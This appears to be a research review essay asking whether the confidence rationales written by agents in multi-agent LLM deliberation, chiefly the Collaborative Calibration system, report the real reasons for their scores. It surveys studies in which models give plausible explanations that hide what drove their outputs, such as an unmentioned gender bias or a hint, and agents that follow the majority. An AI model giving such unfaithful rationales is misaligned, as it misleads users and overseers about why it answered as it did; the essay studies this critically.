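# Rationales for confidence scores in multi-agent deliberation: do they give the real reasons?

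## What it means for an explanation of confidence to be faithful

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can estimate how likely their answers are to be right. Some systems have several copies of a model discuss the question before settling on an estimate. Each copy, or agent, reads what the others answered or argued and then revises its own answer, which researchers call deliberation or debate. *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such system, Collaborative Calibration, in which each agent also writes a few sentences on whether and why it would adjust its estimate. These sentences, called a confidence rationale, are meant to show a reader the reasons for the estimate, but it is far from obvious that they do.

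Suppose six agents discuss a science question, and one gives its answer a confidence of 0.8. It then learns that four of the other five disagree, and it reads an argument for the rival answer. It keeps its answer, lowers its confidence to 0.6 and writes that the opposing argument was sound. The argument may have caused the drop, or the agent may only have followed the majority, in which case it would have dropped to 0.6 even if the argument had been nonsense. A reader would see the same sentence and the same number either way.

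Models do follow one another without seeing any reasons. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and examined the questions on which the agents disagreed. When asked to reconsider with no information about the others, the agents changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29.3% to another agent's choice when shown only the others' choices, without arguments. These figures concern answers, and confidence scores might behave differently, but they make the unflattering reading of the 0.6 a serious possibility.

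### Scores and calibration

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 (or a verbal class that stands for a range of numbers) giving the estimated chance that an answer is correct. A program can compute one from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, or it can ask the model the same question ten times and count how often it gets the same answer. The simplest method is to ask the model for a score, which is called its stated confidence. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for instance, contains the model's own earlier answer and ten phrases to choose from, running from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). It also includes an instruction to give no reasoning or explanation, so a model can produce a score without writing any reasons for it.

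Calibration is agreement between the scores and the share of answers that turn out correct: of the answers that a well-calibrated model scores at 0.7, about 70% are right. Two measures are standard, and for both of them lower is better. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence score p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

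ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Take twenty answers. The model scores ten of them at 0.9, and seven of those are correct. It scores the other ten at 0.6, and six of those are correct. The gap is 0.2 in the 0.9 group and zero in the 0.6 group, and each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. For the Brier score, each correct answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, while at 0.6 the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The sum is 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 4.90, and dividing by twenty gives 0.245. Had the model written 0.7 where it wrote 0.9, the ECE would have fallen to zero but the Brier score only to 0.225, because scores of 0.6 and 0.7 leave a good deal of doubt about any single answer. (Anyone comparing papers should know that Yang and colleagues describe ECE as an average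 squared error. Read that way, the example gives 0.02. The absolute gap is the usual definition.)

If each of the twenty answers came with a rationale, neither formula would use it. The ECE would still be 0.10 and the Brier score still 0.245 if the rationales were shuffled at random or all replaced with the same irrelevant sentence. A system whose agents write rationales may well reach a lower ECE than one whose agents do not, since writing them may change the confidence scores. That would be evidence that writing rationales has an effect, but not that the rationales are true.

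Conversely, poor calibration is not by itself a sign of poor explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) collected explanations from 18 models, along with a confidence label of high, medium or low, and measured how much each explanation helped other models predict what the explaining model would do. The labels were a poor guide to whether answers were correct, but across the whole dataset, higher confidence went with more helpful explanations. This pattern was consistent among the leading proprietary models and absent or mixed among smaller open-weight ones. The study did not test confidence rationales, because the models were explaining their answers rather than their confidence.

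*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "faithful" in a different sense. Its term "faithful calibration" means the match between how certain a model's wording sounds (D) and an estimate of how certain the model is internally (C), and it scores each step of the model's reasoning as 1 − |D − C|. This score measures the level of confidence, not the reasons for it. If the agent in the opening case sounded 0.6 certain and was estimated to be 0.6 certain internally, it would get a perfect score even if its sentence about the sound argument were false.

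### Reasons for an answer and reasons for a score

One test question for Collaborative Calibration asks which element, discovered in 1898, is named after the Greek word for "new". The Greek word is *neos*, which is a reason to answer "neon" but not a reason for a confidence of 0.8 rather than 0.95. A reason for the score could be that the model might be confusing neon with krypton or xenon, which were also discovered in 1898, that the question has a second reading, or that three other agents answered "xenon".

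The distinction between explaining an answer and explaining a confidence score is easy to lose in a debate, where agents write a lot about why the answer is neon and very little about why their confidence is 0.8. An agent can repeat a correct argument for its answer, call it a confidence rationale, and leave the score unexplained. Most existing research studies explanations of answers, so it provides only limited evidence about explanations of confidence. A finding that models misdescribe why they chose option B makes it more credible that they also misdescribe why they wrote 0.6, but researchers still have to test this.

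### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that actually produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept conflating the two and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse in that situation than one nobody believes.

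In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a line of description. It chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender. Each explanation seems plausible on its own, and only the comparison shows that gender influenced the choice.

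Asking people whether an explanation seems faithful does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that someone who already understood the model would not need an explanation, and someone who does not understand it can only judge how convincing the explanation is. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in the input when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the output when words were highlighted, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached its output. Confidence rationales could be useful in the same way. If agents happened to write fluent rationales for reliable scores and clumsy ones for unreliable scores, readers could tell which scores to trust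 without learning how the agents arrived at them.

Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it wrong to treat faithfulness as all or nothing, and wanted a graded measure. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it goes wrong. Matton and colleagues supply a graded measure for explanations of answers, which count as more faithful the more closely the factors they cite match those that change the answer when altered.

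Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree matters most when an explanation omits something. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the common practice of calling an explanation unfaithful whenever it omits something that influenced the model, because this assumes that a model's whole computation can be told as a step-by-step story. The objection seems right but incomplete. Suppose the opposing argument accounts for 0.05 of the drop from 0.8 to 0.6, and the headcount for 0.15. An agent that mentions only the argument gives a true but minor cause and omits the main one. If the argument accounts for none of the drop, the agent's explanation is false. Both explanations would mislead a reader deciding whether to trust the 0.6, though not equally.

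### Two meanings of "rationalisation"

"Rationalization", a word in the title of Yang and colleagues' paper, has two nearly opposite meanings. In language-processing research it often just means producing a rationale, with no suggestion that the rationale is suspect. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, a survey by Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), uses the word interchangeably with "explanation" and "justification". It defines rationalization as justifying a model's output with a natural-language explanation, which a system either extracts from the input or writes itself. The survey traces this usage to 2007, when the aim was to improve text classification with reasons supplied by human annotators.

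In psychology and everyday speech, to rationalise is to find respectable reasons for an action that had other causes. Research on language models uses the word in the same sense. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) studies cases in which a model's written reasoning defends an answer that a hint in the prompt had already determined.

An older paper falls between the two usages. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) built a program that commented on the moves of an automated player in the arcade game Frogger. They recorded twelve people thinking aloud as they played, and trained a translation network to turn game states and moves into similar remarks. The remarks were meant to sound like what a person would have said after making the same move. *Rationalization* is unusually open about the fact that they did not need to represent how the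 player had chosen it. It argues that people also make up plausible explanations on the spot, and that listeners still get something out of them. That seems reasonable for game commentary, but it is a poor standard for explaining a number that someone may use to decide whether to rely on an answer.

### How a rationale can be related to its score

A confidence rationale and its score could be connected in three ways. The model may compute the score from the rationale. Both may follow from an earlier internal state. Or the model may settle on the score first and then write the rationale to justify it.

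Collaborative Calibration aims to compute the score from the rationale. The agent writes its rationale in one model call, and a second call, with that rationale in the prompt, produces the final score. If this works as intended, editing the rationale before the second call should change the score.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that the models they tested form an estimate of confidence while answering, store it at the position just after the answer, and retrieve it when asked for a rating. In their main experiments the models wrote no reasoning before the score, so the same may not hold when an agent writes a rationale first. If a stored estimate does influence both the score and the rationale, the rationale could be accurate, but this isn't guaranteed because the estimate may not include what made the model unsure.

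The best evidence for after-the-fact justification comes from studies of models' answers rather than their confidence scores. Mirtaheri and Belkin put hints into multiple-choice questions and trained classifiers on the internal activity of three small open-weight models. Before a model had written any reasoning, the classifiers could predict whether it would switch to the hinted option about as well as a separate language model that read the whole text afterwards. The hint that worked best was an answer placed in the conversation as if the model had already given it, with a request to explain the reasoning. An agent that is given a confidence score as its own and has to explain it is in a similar position.

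However, a rationale given after a decision can still be truthful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that after-the-fact reasoning and unfaithful reasoning do not always occur together. When models' initial belief was strong, they mostly gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, which researchers often take as a sign of after-the-fact reasoning. Unfaithful reasoning was more likely when the initial belief was weak.

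Computing the score from the rationale does not make the rationale faithful either, because a text can affect the score without giving the true reasons for it. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, added to some questions a line stating that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, or hid the option in a block of metadata. They then tracked the probability of the model's final answer after each step of its written reasoning. Some models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning moved towards the suggested option step by step as they wrote, so the text influenced the answer, but it never acknowledged the suggestion. In other models the probability was high from the start and barely moved, so the text had little effect on the answer, although it openly admitted the suggestion's influence.

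A model's written reasoning can help produce its answer and still hide what led to it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, reports an experiment that shows how. A model had written reasoning under the influence of a wrong hint without mentioning the hint. The model then continued from longer and longer opening portions of that reasoning, a hundred times from each, in a prompt without the hint. The more of the reasoning it was given, the more often it generally reached the wrong answer. The post's explanation is that the hint makes each sentence in its favour slightly more likely, say from a 5% chance to 10%, and that these small effects add up. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares an unmentioned hint to a note with the answer that someone slips to a student before an exam. To extend the comparison,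 the student may write out a full derivation in which each line leads to the next, but still have looked for that derivation because of the note.

The same could happen to the agent that went from 0.8 to 0.6. Knowing that four others disagree could make it more likely to write that the opposing argument is sound, and writing that sentence would then lower its score. Deleting the sentence would bring the score back up, so the rationale would pass the obvious check, even though the agent would never have written that sentence without the four dissenters. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that when a design is claimed to produce trustworthy explanations by construction, that claim still needs testing.

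### What could have set the score

At least five things could influence an agent's confidence in a deliberation: its first estimate, the number of agents who disagree, the content of the arguments, the ratings that other agents gave those arguments, and the wording of the prompt. An agent that starts at 0.8 may finish higher than one that starts at 0.5, regardless of what it reads in between. A rating of "excellent" could sway an agent even if the argument itself had no effect on it.

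There is evidence that the number of agents who agree affects the answers other agents give. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), when all the other agents gave the same wrong answer, 56.8% of initially wrong answers changed from a different mistake to that one. When the others were divided, the figure was 20.7%.

The wording of the prompt is the possible cause that is easiest to forget, because it never appears in the debate. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o its own earlier answers to difficult science questions. It changed 8.8% of them when asked to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Wording can shape the rationale as well as the score. In Collaborative Calibration, the prompt includes an instruction to consider "group consensus", so an agent that writes about consensus may have picked up the phrase from the prompt. Some of the changes may also be random. When Hao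 and colleagues asked the model each question three times, 22.4% of the pairs of responses disagreed, and a true explanation of a random difference would not mention an argument.

These causes tend to occur together in an ordinary debate. An answer with four supporters will often also have the better argument and higher ratings, so a drop in confidence after a good argument could be due to any of them. Separating them requires changing one and holding the others fixed. For the agent in the opening case, that means rerunning the discussion once with the four dissenters but no argument, and once with the argument but no dissenters. If the score falls to 0.6 with only the dissenters and stays at 0.8 with only the argument, the agent did not give the real reason when it cited the sound argument.

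## How Collaborative Calibration produces scores and rationales

A researcher can rerun a discussion with one possible cause removed only if they know what each agent reads before it writes its score. In Collaborative Calibration, each agent reads only a few things, and the agent that explains a score is different from the one that first produced it.

Yang and colleagues divide the procedure into two stages. First, each agent in a group of "expert agents" answers the question independently. A second group, the "general agents", then receives those answers, argues for them and revises them. The procedure uses only prompts and doesn't train any model, but selecting the experts requires a set of questions with known answers.

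### Picking the experts

An expert agent is a language model paired with one of four methods of answering: reasoning step by step, writing a program that computes the answer, splitting the question into smaller ones and searching for their answers, or writing out relevant background knowledge before answering. To find out which methods suit a task, Yang and colleagues test each method with each model on practice questions. A correct answer given with confidence c earns c points, a wrong one loses c points, and an abstention earns nothing. An agent that gives two correct answers with confidence 0.9 and 0.6 and a wrong one with confidence 0.8 averages (0.9 + 0.6 − 0.8) / 3 = 0.23.

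Agents that average less than 0.2 drop out. The rest get places in the group roughly in proportion to e raised to the power of their average. An agent with a perfect average of 1 therefore gets only about 2.2 (e^0.8) times as many places as one that averages 0.2.

The paper calls this a calibration score, but it favours overconfidence. An agent that is right 70% of the time averages 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.28 if it always gives a confidence of 0.7, which is perfectly calibrated, but 0.40 if it always claims 1.0. Any agent that is right more than half the time does best by claiming certainty, so the experts selected may well be overconfident. Yang and colleagues do warn that the first scores are often unreliable and need further calibration, which the second stage is meant to provide.

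The Collaborative Calibration experiments used a group of six experts, two for each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from Cohere, and Mistral-7B, a small open model. The selection procedure picked step-by-step reasoning for all tasks, along with programs for arithmetic and background knowledge for the other tasks.

### First answers and first scores

The experts do not all arrive at their scores in the same way. Models that can only be reached through a company's interface state their confidence. The prompt asks for a short answer and tells the model to rate, from 0 to 1, how ambiguous the question is, how complex it is and how able the model is to solve it. On that basis the model gives its overall confidence. For an open model, a program computes the score from the probabilities of the N tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model wrote:

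C = P(w₁, …, w_N)^(1/N)

This score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. The score measures only how predictable the wording was to the model.

GPT-3.5 then merges answers that mean the same thing, such as "neon" and "Ne". The first stage ends with a list of distinct answers, called stances, each with the number of agents that gave it and their average confidence.

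The ratings of ambiguity, complexity and ability would be useful in a confidence rationale, because the model was supposed to base its score on them. However, the second-stage prompts don't include them. An agent that has to explain why a score of 0.75 should stay the same or change receives that score but no information about how it was produced.

### Defending an assigned answer

Suppose four experts answered "neon", with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and two answered "xenon", with 0.7 and 0.5. The second stage starts with six general agents, all GPT-3.5 with no special method. The system assigns them answers in the same proportions, so four get "neon" and two get "xenon". None of these six agents has answered the question, but a later prompt presents each agent's assigned answer as its "original answer" and supplies an original confidence score. The first stage passes on an average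 score for each answer, so the neon agents presumably all start at 0.75 and the xenon agents at 0.6, though this is not explicit in the paper.

Assigning answers resembles the hint that worked best for Mirtaheri and Belkin, but it is not meant to mislead the model. Yang and colleagues do it so that several lines of reasoning are considered and the majority answer is not accepted automatically.

Each agent then writes up to three sentences on why its assigned answer is correct. Under the argument prompt, it must leave out anything that does not support the answer, so an agent with doubts about xenon should not mention them. Ambiguity in the question is the only source of uncertainty it is asked to discuss, and it does so by addressing the interpretation on which its answer depends.

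Other agents rate each argument for consistency, clarity and conciseness as "bad", "modest", "good" or "excellent", and the prompt forbids them to give reasons. The published version of this prompt also reminds the rater that it supported the answer the argument defends earlier in the debate. Each argument gets feedback from two agents. In a separate fact-checking step, an agent lists the argument's premises, and if the model is unsure about one of them, a second agent checks it with a search engine and flags false statements. An argument for xenon could be consistent, clear and concise, and only the fact check would count against it.

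### Writing the rationale

After the ratings, each agent reconsiders its answer and writes its confidence rationale. Yang and colleagues describe this step with an equation:

Y_post, R_conf = M(Y_prior, C_prior, A_p, F_Ap, A_n, F_An)

The model, M, receives the agent's original answer and confidence (Y_prior and C_prior), one argument for that answer (A_p), one argument against it (A_n), and the summarised ratings and feedback on both arguments (the two F terms). It returns a final answer (Y_post) and a rationale (R_conf).

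The actual prompt also includes two numbers that are missing from the equation. A neon agent reads that two people disagreed with it and that three others agreed, so it can respond to the headcount as well as to the arguments and their ratings. An experiment that separates headcounts from arguments in this system therefore has to alter those two numbers.

The headcount also covers more of the group than the arguments do. An agent sees one argument from each side, drawn at random from those available. If six agents all hold different answers, each learns that the other five disagree with it but reads an argument for only one of their answers.

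The prompt requires the agent to write its answer first, then its rationale, then its confidence score. Because a language model writes from left to right, the rationale cannot have helped to produce the answer, though it can still affect the score. The prompt also tells the agent to consider its "original belief, group consensus, and new observations". An agent that works through these three items will produce something that looks like a full set of reasons, whatever its score actually depends on.

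### What the last call can see

The score comes from a separate call to the model. The paper defines it as

C_post = P(Y_reference = Y_post | Y_post, R_conf, M)

or the probability that the final answer matches the reference answer, given that final answer and the rationale. The published prompt for this call differs from the equation. It contains the original confidence score, which the equation leaves out, and the rationale, and it asks for a final confidence between 0 and 1. It contains neither the question nor the answer.

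Taken literally, the prompt requires the model to estimate the chance that an answer is correct without seeing the answer, unless the rationale mentions it. This seems odd, and the prompt opens with "Recall", which suggests that the model may still see the earlier conversation. The paper doesn't make clear whether it does. Yang and colleagues have released their code, and the first thing to check before testing these rationales is which messages it sends in the last call, because the two possibilities have very different consequences.

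If the last call contains only the prompt as published, the debate can affect an agent's final score only through the rationale. A strong argument for xenon, for example, could lower a neon agent's score only by changing what the agent wrote. This would be valuable because a reader would see nearly everything the model was given when it produced the score, and could give the same two items to another model and compare the results. The rationale might still be untruthful, but it would have some effect on the score.

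If the model's input includes the whole conversation, the model can use the headcounts, ratings and arguments directly and might not use the rationale at all. One way to test this would be to keep the conversation but replace the rationale with one from a different question. If the final score stays the same, the rationale did not affect it.

Another problem arises when an agent changes its answer, say from xenon to neon. The last prompt gives the original confidence "for your answer" as 0.6, but that was the confidence in xenon. It has no clear bearing on neon, and if anything, higher confidence in xenon should have meant lower confidence in neon. The agent can recognize the mismatch only if the rationale mentions the switch or the earlier conversation is still in its context.

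### Four published rationales

Yang and colleagues print four sample rationales that GPT-3.5 wrote for questions from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They omit the questions and the scores before and after deliberation, except for one original score that appears in one rationale. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the scores moved as the rationales recommended, but they can check whether the stated reasons make sense given what the agent had been shown.

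The first rationale is about the behaviour of a chemical compound. Its argument is that many factors influence this behaviour, so it would be appropriate to adjust the confidence score to account for them. It doesn't specify whether to raise or lower the score. If the last call contains only this rationale and the original score, the model has to guess the direction. A charitable reader might take the remark about many factors to mean that the question is too vague to answer with confidence, which would be a reason to lower the score.

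The second begins "My original belief was based on my understanding of fungal reproduction". This cannot be an accurate report, because the agent was given its original answer from the first stage, and nothing in the prompt describes how an expert arrived at it. GPT-3.5 may well know something about fungi, but that knowledge was not the source of the answer it was assigned. The procedure is enough to establish this, without comparing models or changing the input.

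In the same rationale, the agent then cites the group's unanimous agreement and decides to leave the score unchanged. This is defensible, but the agent could just as easily have cited unanimity as a reason to raise the score.

In the third, about the electric charge of ionic compounds, the agent reports that the new observations support an argument about the role of anions and that most of the group disagreed with the original answer. It concludes that the score should "be adjusted", again without saying whether up or down. If the agent had just switched to the majority's answer, the same facts would be a reason for high confidence in the new answer, so a reader can't assume that the score should fall.

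The fourth is the most informative about the roles of arguments and headcounts. The agent writes that the arguments for and against its answer both received high soundness scores, but that the majority agreed with the argument for it. It then recommends raising the original 0.60 because of the "stronger supporting argument" and the group's alignment. Yet the only difference it reports between the two arguments is the number of agents on each side. The published rating prompt doesn't include soundness, so the term must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the feedback summary or the agent's own paraphrase.

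All four rationales contain the phrase "group consensus", and three mention "new observations". Both phrases come from the prompt. Running the same debates without the instruction to consider consensus would show how much the mentions of it depend on the prompt. The authors chose the four examples, and four is too few to show how common any of these faults is.

### From six scores to one

The system gives the user one answer and one confidence score for the whole group. The agents choose the answer by majority vote, and their final scores are averaged, but the paper doesn't make clear which agents' scores are included. In the main text, the final confidences are aggregated into a mean, which could include every agent, while in the diagram's caption a majority vote yields the aggregated confidence, which could mean that only the agents who chose the winning answer are included.

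Say five agents end up with answer A, at 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and one ends up with answer B at 0.9. There are at least three ways to score A:

| Rule | Calculation | Score for A |
|---|---|---|
| Average over A's supporters | 3.8 / 5 | 0.76 |
| Average over all six agents | 4.7 / 6 | 0.78 |
| Share of the votes | 5 / 6 | 0.83 |

Because the rule averages every agent's confidence, adding the sixth agent raises the group's confidence in A from 0.76 to 0.78, even though that agent is 90% sure of a rival answer. If the rule had counted that agent as giving A the remaining 0.1, the group's score would have been 3.9 / 6 = 0.65.

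Suppose the agent at 0.6 changes its answer from A to B and keeps its score of 0.6. The average over A's supporters rises from 0.76 to 0.80, because the least confident of them has left. The average over all six agents stays at 0.78, and A's share of the votes falls to 0.67. Under the first rule, the group's confidence in A rises even though A lost a supporter and no agent raised its own score. All six rationales could be truthful, and a reader would still not learn from them why the group's score rose.

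Yang and colleagues describe the rationales as justifications for the final scores. This can be true of each agent's own score, but they describe no step that combines the six rationales into an explanation of the group's score. Such an explanation would have to list the votes, the individual scores and the rule for combining them. A few lines of code could print a faithful explanation of this kind, but a full explanation would also need to include why each agent gave the score it did.

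### The calibration results

Yang and colleagues released the paper in April 2024, so its figures describe GPT-3.5 and other models of that generation. They tested six tasks: school mathematics (GSM8K), general knowledge (TriviaQA), science questions (SciQ), ambiguous questions (AmbigQA), reasoning about dates, and business ethics. They drew 300 random questions for each task except business ethics, which had fewer, so they used them all. The comparison methods ran on GPT-3.5. One sampled six answers and combined the level of agreement among them with the model's stated confidence, and others used different ways of asking for confidence or averaging it. The table compares Collaborative Calibration with the best result from any comparison method on each task. Lower numbers are better throughout.

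| Task | ECE, Collaborative Calibration | ECE, best alternative | Brier, Collaborative Calibration | Brier, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | **0.086** | 0.093 | **0.213** | 0.620 |
| General knowledge | 0.070 | **0.054** | 0.062 | **0.050** |
| Science questions | **0.035** | 0.053 | 0.129 | **0.094** |
| Ambiguous questions | **0.026** | 0.052 | 0.126 | **0.098** |
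| Dates | **0.055** | 0.092 | **0.130** | 0.162 |
| Business ethics | 0.132 | **0.124** | 0.203 | **0.163** |

The system has the lowest ECE on four of the six tasks, the result the paper emphasises, but the lowest Brier score on only two. The paper calls its Brier scores similar to those of the alternatives, which understates the gap on science questions, where the system scores 0.129 and an alternative scores 0.094.

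A low ECE does not guarantee a low Brier score. On science and ambiguous questions, Collaborative Calibration matched its confidence to its accuracy better than the alternatives did, but it must also have been less accurate or worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The results table does not list accuracy, so we can't tell which.

Some of the wins are hard to interpret. In school mathematics, Collaborative Calibration's ECE is only 0.007 lower than the best alternative's. With 300 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so a difference of that size could easily be chance. The large gap in Brier score on the same task has a different cause. The only alternative with a Brier score on this task is the one with six samples, and its ECE was 0.657. If nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence, as the paper's plots indicate,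 it can't have answered much more than a third of the questions correctly. Agents that reason step by step or write programs would beat it at arithmetic without any deliberation.

More generally, any advantage Collaborative Calibration has over the alternatives may not come from the debate or the rationales. The alternatives used only GPT-3.5, while Collaborative Calibration also used Mistral-7B, Cohere's model, a search engine, and a choice of methods tuned on practice questions. Any of these could explain the advantage. Yang and colleagues included Cohere's model because it was arguably better calibrated than GPT-3.5, and Mistral-7B because it offered more reliable scores based on token probabilities.

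A comparison on the general-knowledge task removes some of these differences. Yang and colleagues measured calibration after the first stage, when the mixed group of experts had answered, and again after the second. Both the ECE and the Brier score fell considerably. This is reasonable evidence that the second stage as a whole improved the scores on this task, although the complete system still did worse there than the method with six samples from GPT-3.5. But the second stage combines arguments, ratings, fact checks, headcounts, a new vote and the rationale. It also changes how the scores are produced, since GPT-3.5 generated all the final ones as text, whereas some of the earlier ones were computed from Mistral-7B's token probabilities.

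One could test what the rationales add by rerunning the second stage with agents giving their final scores without first writing rationales. If calibration stayed the same, the rationales would be unnecessary for good scores, though they might still be true. Yang and colleagues do not report such a run or test whether the rationales give the agents' real reasons. They say the rationales improve interpretability and offer the four samples as illustrations.

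### Other debates that use confidence scores

Most systems that use confidence in a debate treat the score as a signal and do not try to explain it. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier system, ReConcile, in which different models debate and then take a vote weighted by confidence. Yang and colleagues list the rationales for adjusting confidence among the features that distinguish Collaborative Calibration.

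*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) introduced ConfMAD, in which two models take turns giving a reason, an answer and a confidence score. Each model reads everything written before its turn, including the other's scores. After one initial round and two rounds of debate, the answer with the higher confidence becomes the final answer. The reasons support the answer, and the format doesn't include a reason for the score.

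ConfMAD also shows how a score can become separated from any explanation the model might give for it. The score is either a number that the model states or one computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. A separate calibration program, fitted to earlier answers, then adjusts it. In one version, Platt scaling, the adjusted score is σ(As + B), where s is the raw score, A and B are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. If this turns a stated 0.95 into 0.70, the other agent sees 0.70. Even a truthful explanation of the 0.95 would omit the main reason the other agent sees 0.70, which is that the model had been overconfident on other questions.

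Adding confidence scores helped the debaters. When GPT-4o-mini debated with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the pair's accuracy was 78.3% without scores and 83.3% with scores based on token probabilities and adjusted by Platt scaling. Part of this gain could come from the rule for picking the winner, because without scores a disagreement between two agents was settled at random. But the individual models also finished with better answers. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Llama's own accuracy at the end of the debate was 69.3% without scores and 75.1% with them. Confidence scores can evidently be useful in a debate even when nobody has explained them.

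Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, object that systems like ConfMAD adjust scores from outside and take no account of how agents use the scores they read. They train the model instead. Each agent gives an answer and a whole number from 0 to 10 for its confidence, and passes both on to the others. Training rewards the agent for correct answers and for confidence that fits them. With the confidence w rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and z equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for confidence is proportional to

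z log w + (1 − z) log(1 − w)

Unlike the points Yang and colleagues use to pick their experts, this formula gives an agent its highest average score when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. If the agent is right 70% of the time, a confidence of 0.7 earns −0.61 on average, and a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.76. A single confident mistake lowers the score a lot, since a wrong answer at 0.9 earns −2.30, while a right one earns −0.11.

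The formula contains no term for explanations, and Zhu and colleagues' debate messages consist of answers and scores. Training of this kind could make the scores more trustworthy but harder to explain from the debate. An agent might give a score of 6 because training had lowered its confidence on questions of that type. A rationale that cited only the arguments and the other agents' scores would then leave out the main cause.

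## Where a stated confidence score comes from: comparisons and measurements inside models

Some causes of a confidence score, such as the effects of training, do not appear in the text of a debate, so researchers have to look for them elsewhere. Some compare the confidence a model expresses with how much its answers vary when they repeat a question. Others record activity inside the model as it produces a score, and alter that activity to see whether the score changes.

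### Expressed confidence and repeated answers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, wanted a model's wording to match its intrinsic uncertainty, which they measured by asking the same question repeatedly. If a model says that Barack Obama was born in 1961, a second model checks this claim against 20 further answers from the first. The intrinsic confidence in the claim is the share of those answers that don't contradict it. The second model also rates how decisive the original wording was, meaning the probability that a reader would give the claim on the strength of the wording alone. The score is

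faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

If 12 of the 20 answers are compatible with 1961, the intrinsic confidence is 0.6. Stating 1961 as a certainty then scores 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6, while a hedge that readers take to mean "about 60% likely" scores 1. Needless hedging lowers the score just as much, so a model that gives the same year every time but expresses only 60% confidence also scores 0.6. The score doesn't depend on whether the year is right, so a model that gives the same wrong year 20 times and states it as a certainty scores 1.

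A plain average of these scores over many questions would be misleadingly high for a model whose answers rarely vary. If the model always sounds certain and its average intrinsic confidence is 0.9, it scores 0.9 even though its wording never reflects its confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore also use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts the answers into ten bands of intrinsic confidence, averages the scores within each band and then averages the ten results. On this measure, the model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest band, 0.95 in the highest and 0.5 overall, which Yona and colleagues treat as the baseline for a model whose wording doesn't depend on its confidence.

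However, a model can beat that baseline even if its wording is unrelated to its uncertainty. If it sounded 50% certain about everything, its wording would be off by 0.25 on average across the ten bands, and its cMFG would be 0.75. A score of 0.7 may therefore mean only that a model hedges a lot.

The table gives results on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about obscure people and works.

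| Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt asking for hedges | After training to hedge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 0.52 | 0.52 | – | Yona and colleagues |
| Gemini Ultra | 0.54 | 0.70 | – | Yona and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 0.53 | 0.63 | – | Yona and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | Eikema and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | Eikema and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | Eikema and colleagues |

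The models that Yona and colleagues tested in 2024 never hedged when given the plain prompt. When asked to hedge, they sometimes did, but their hedges were only weakly related to how consistent their answers were. Gemini Ultra's score fell from 0.70 to 0.53 when the prompt included worked examples of good hedging.

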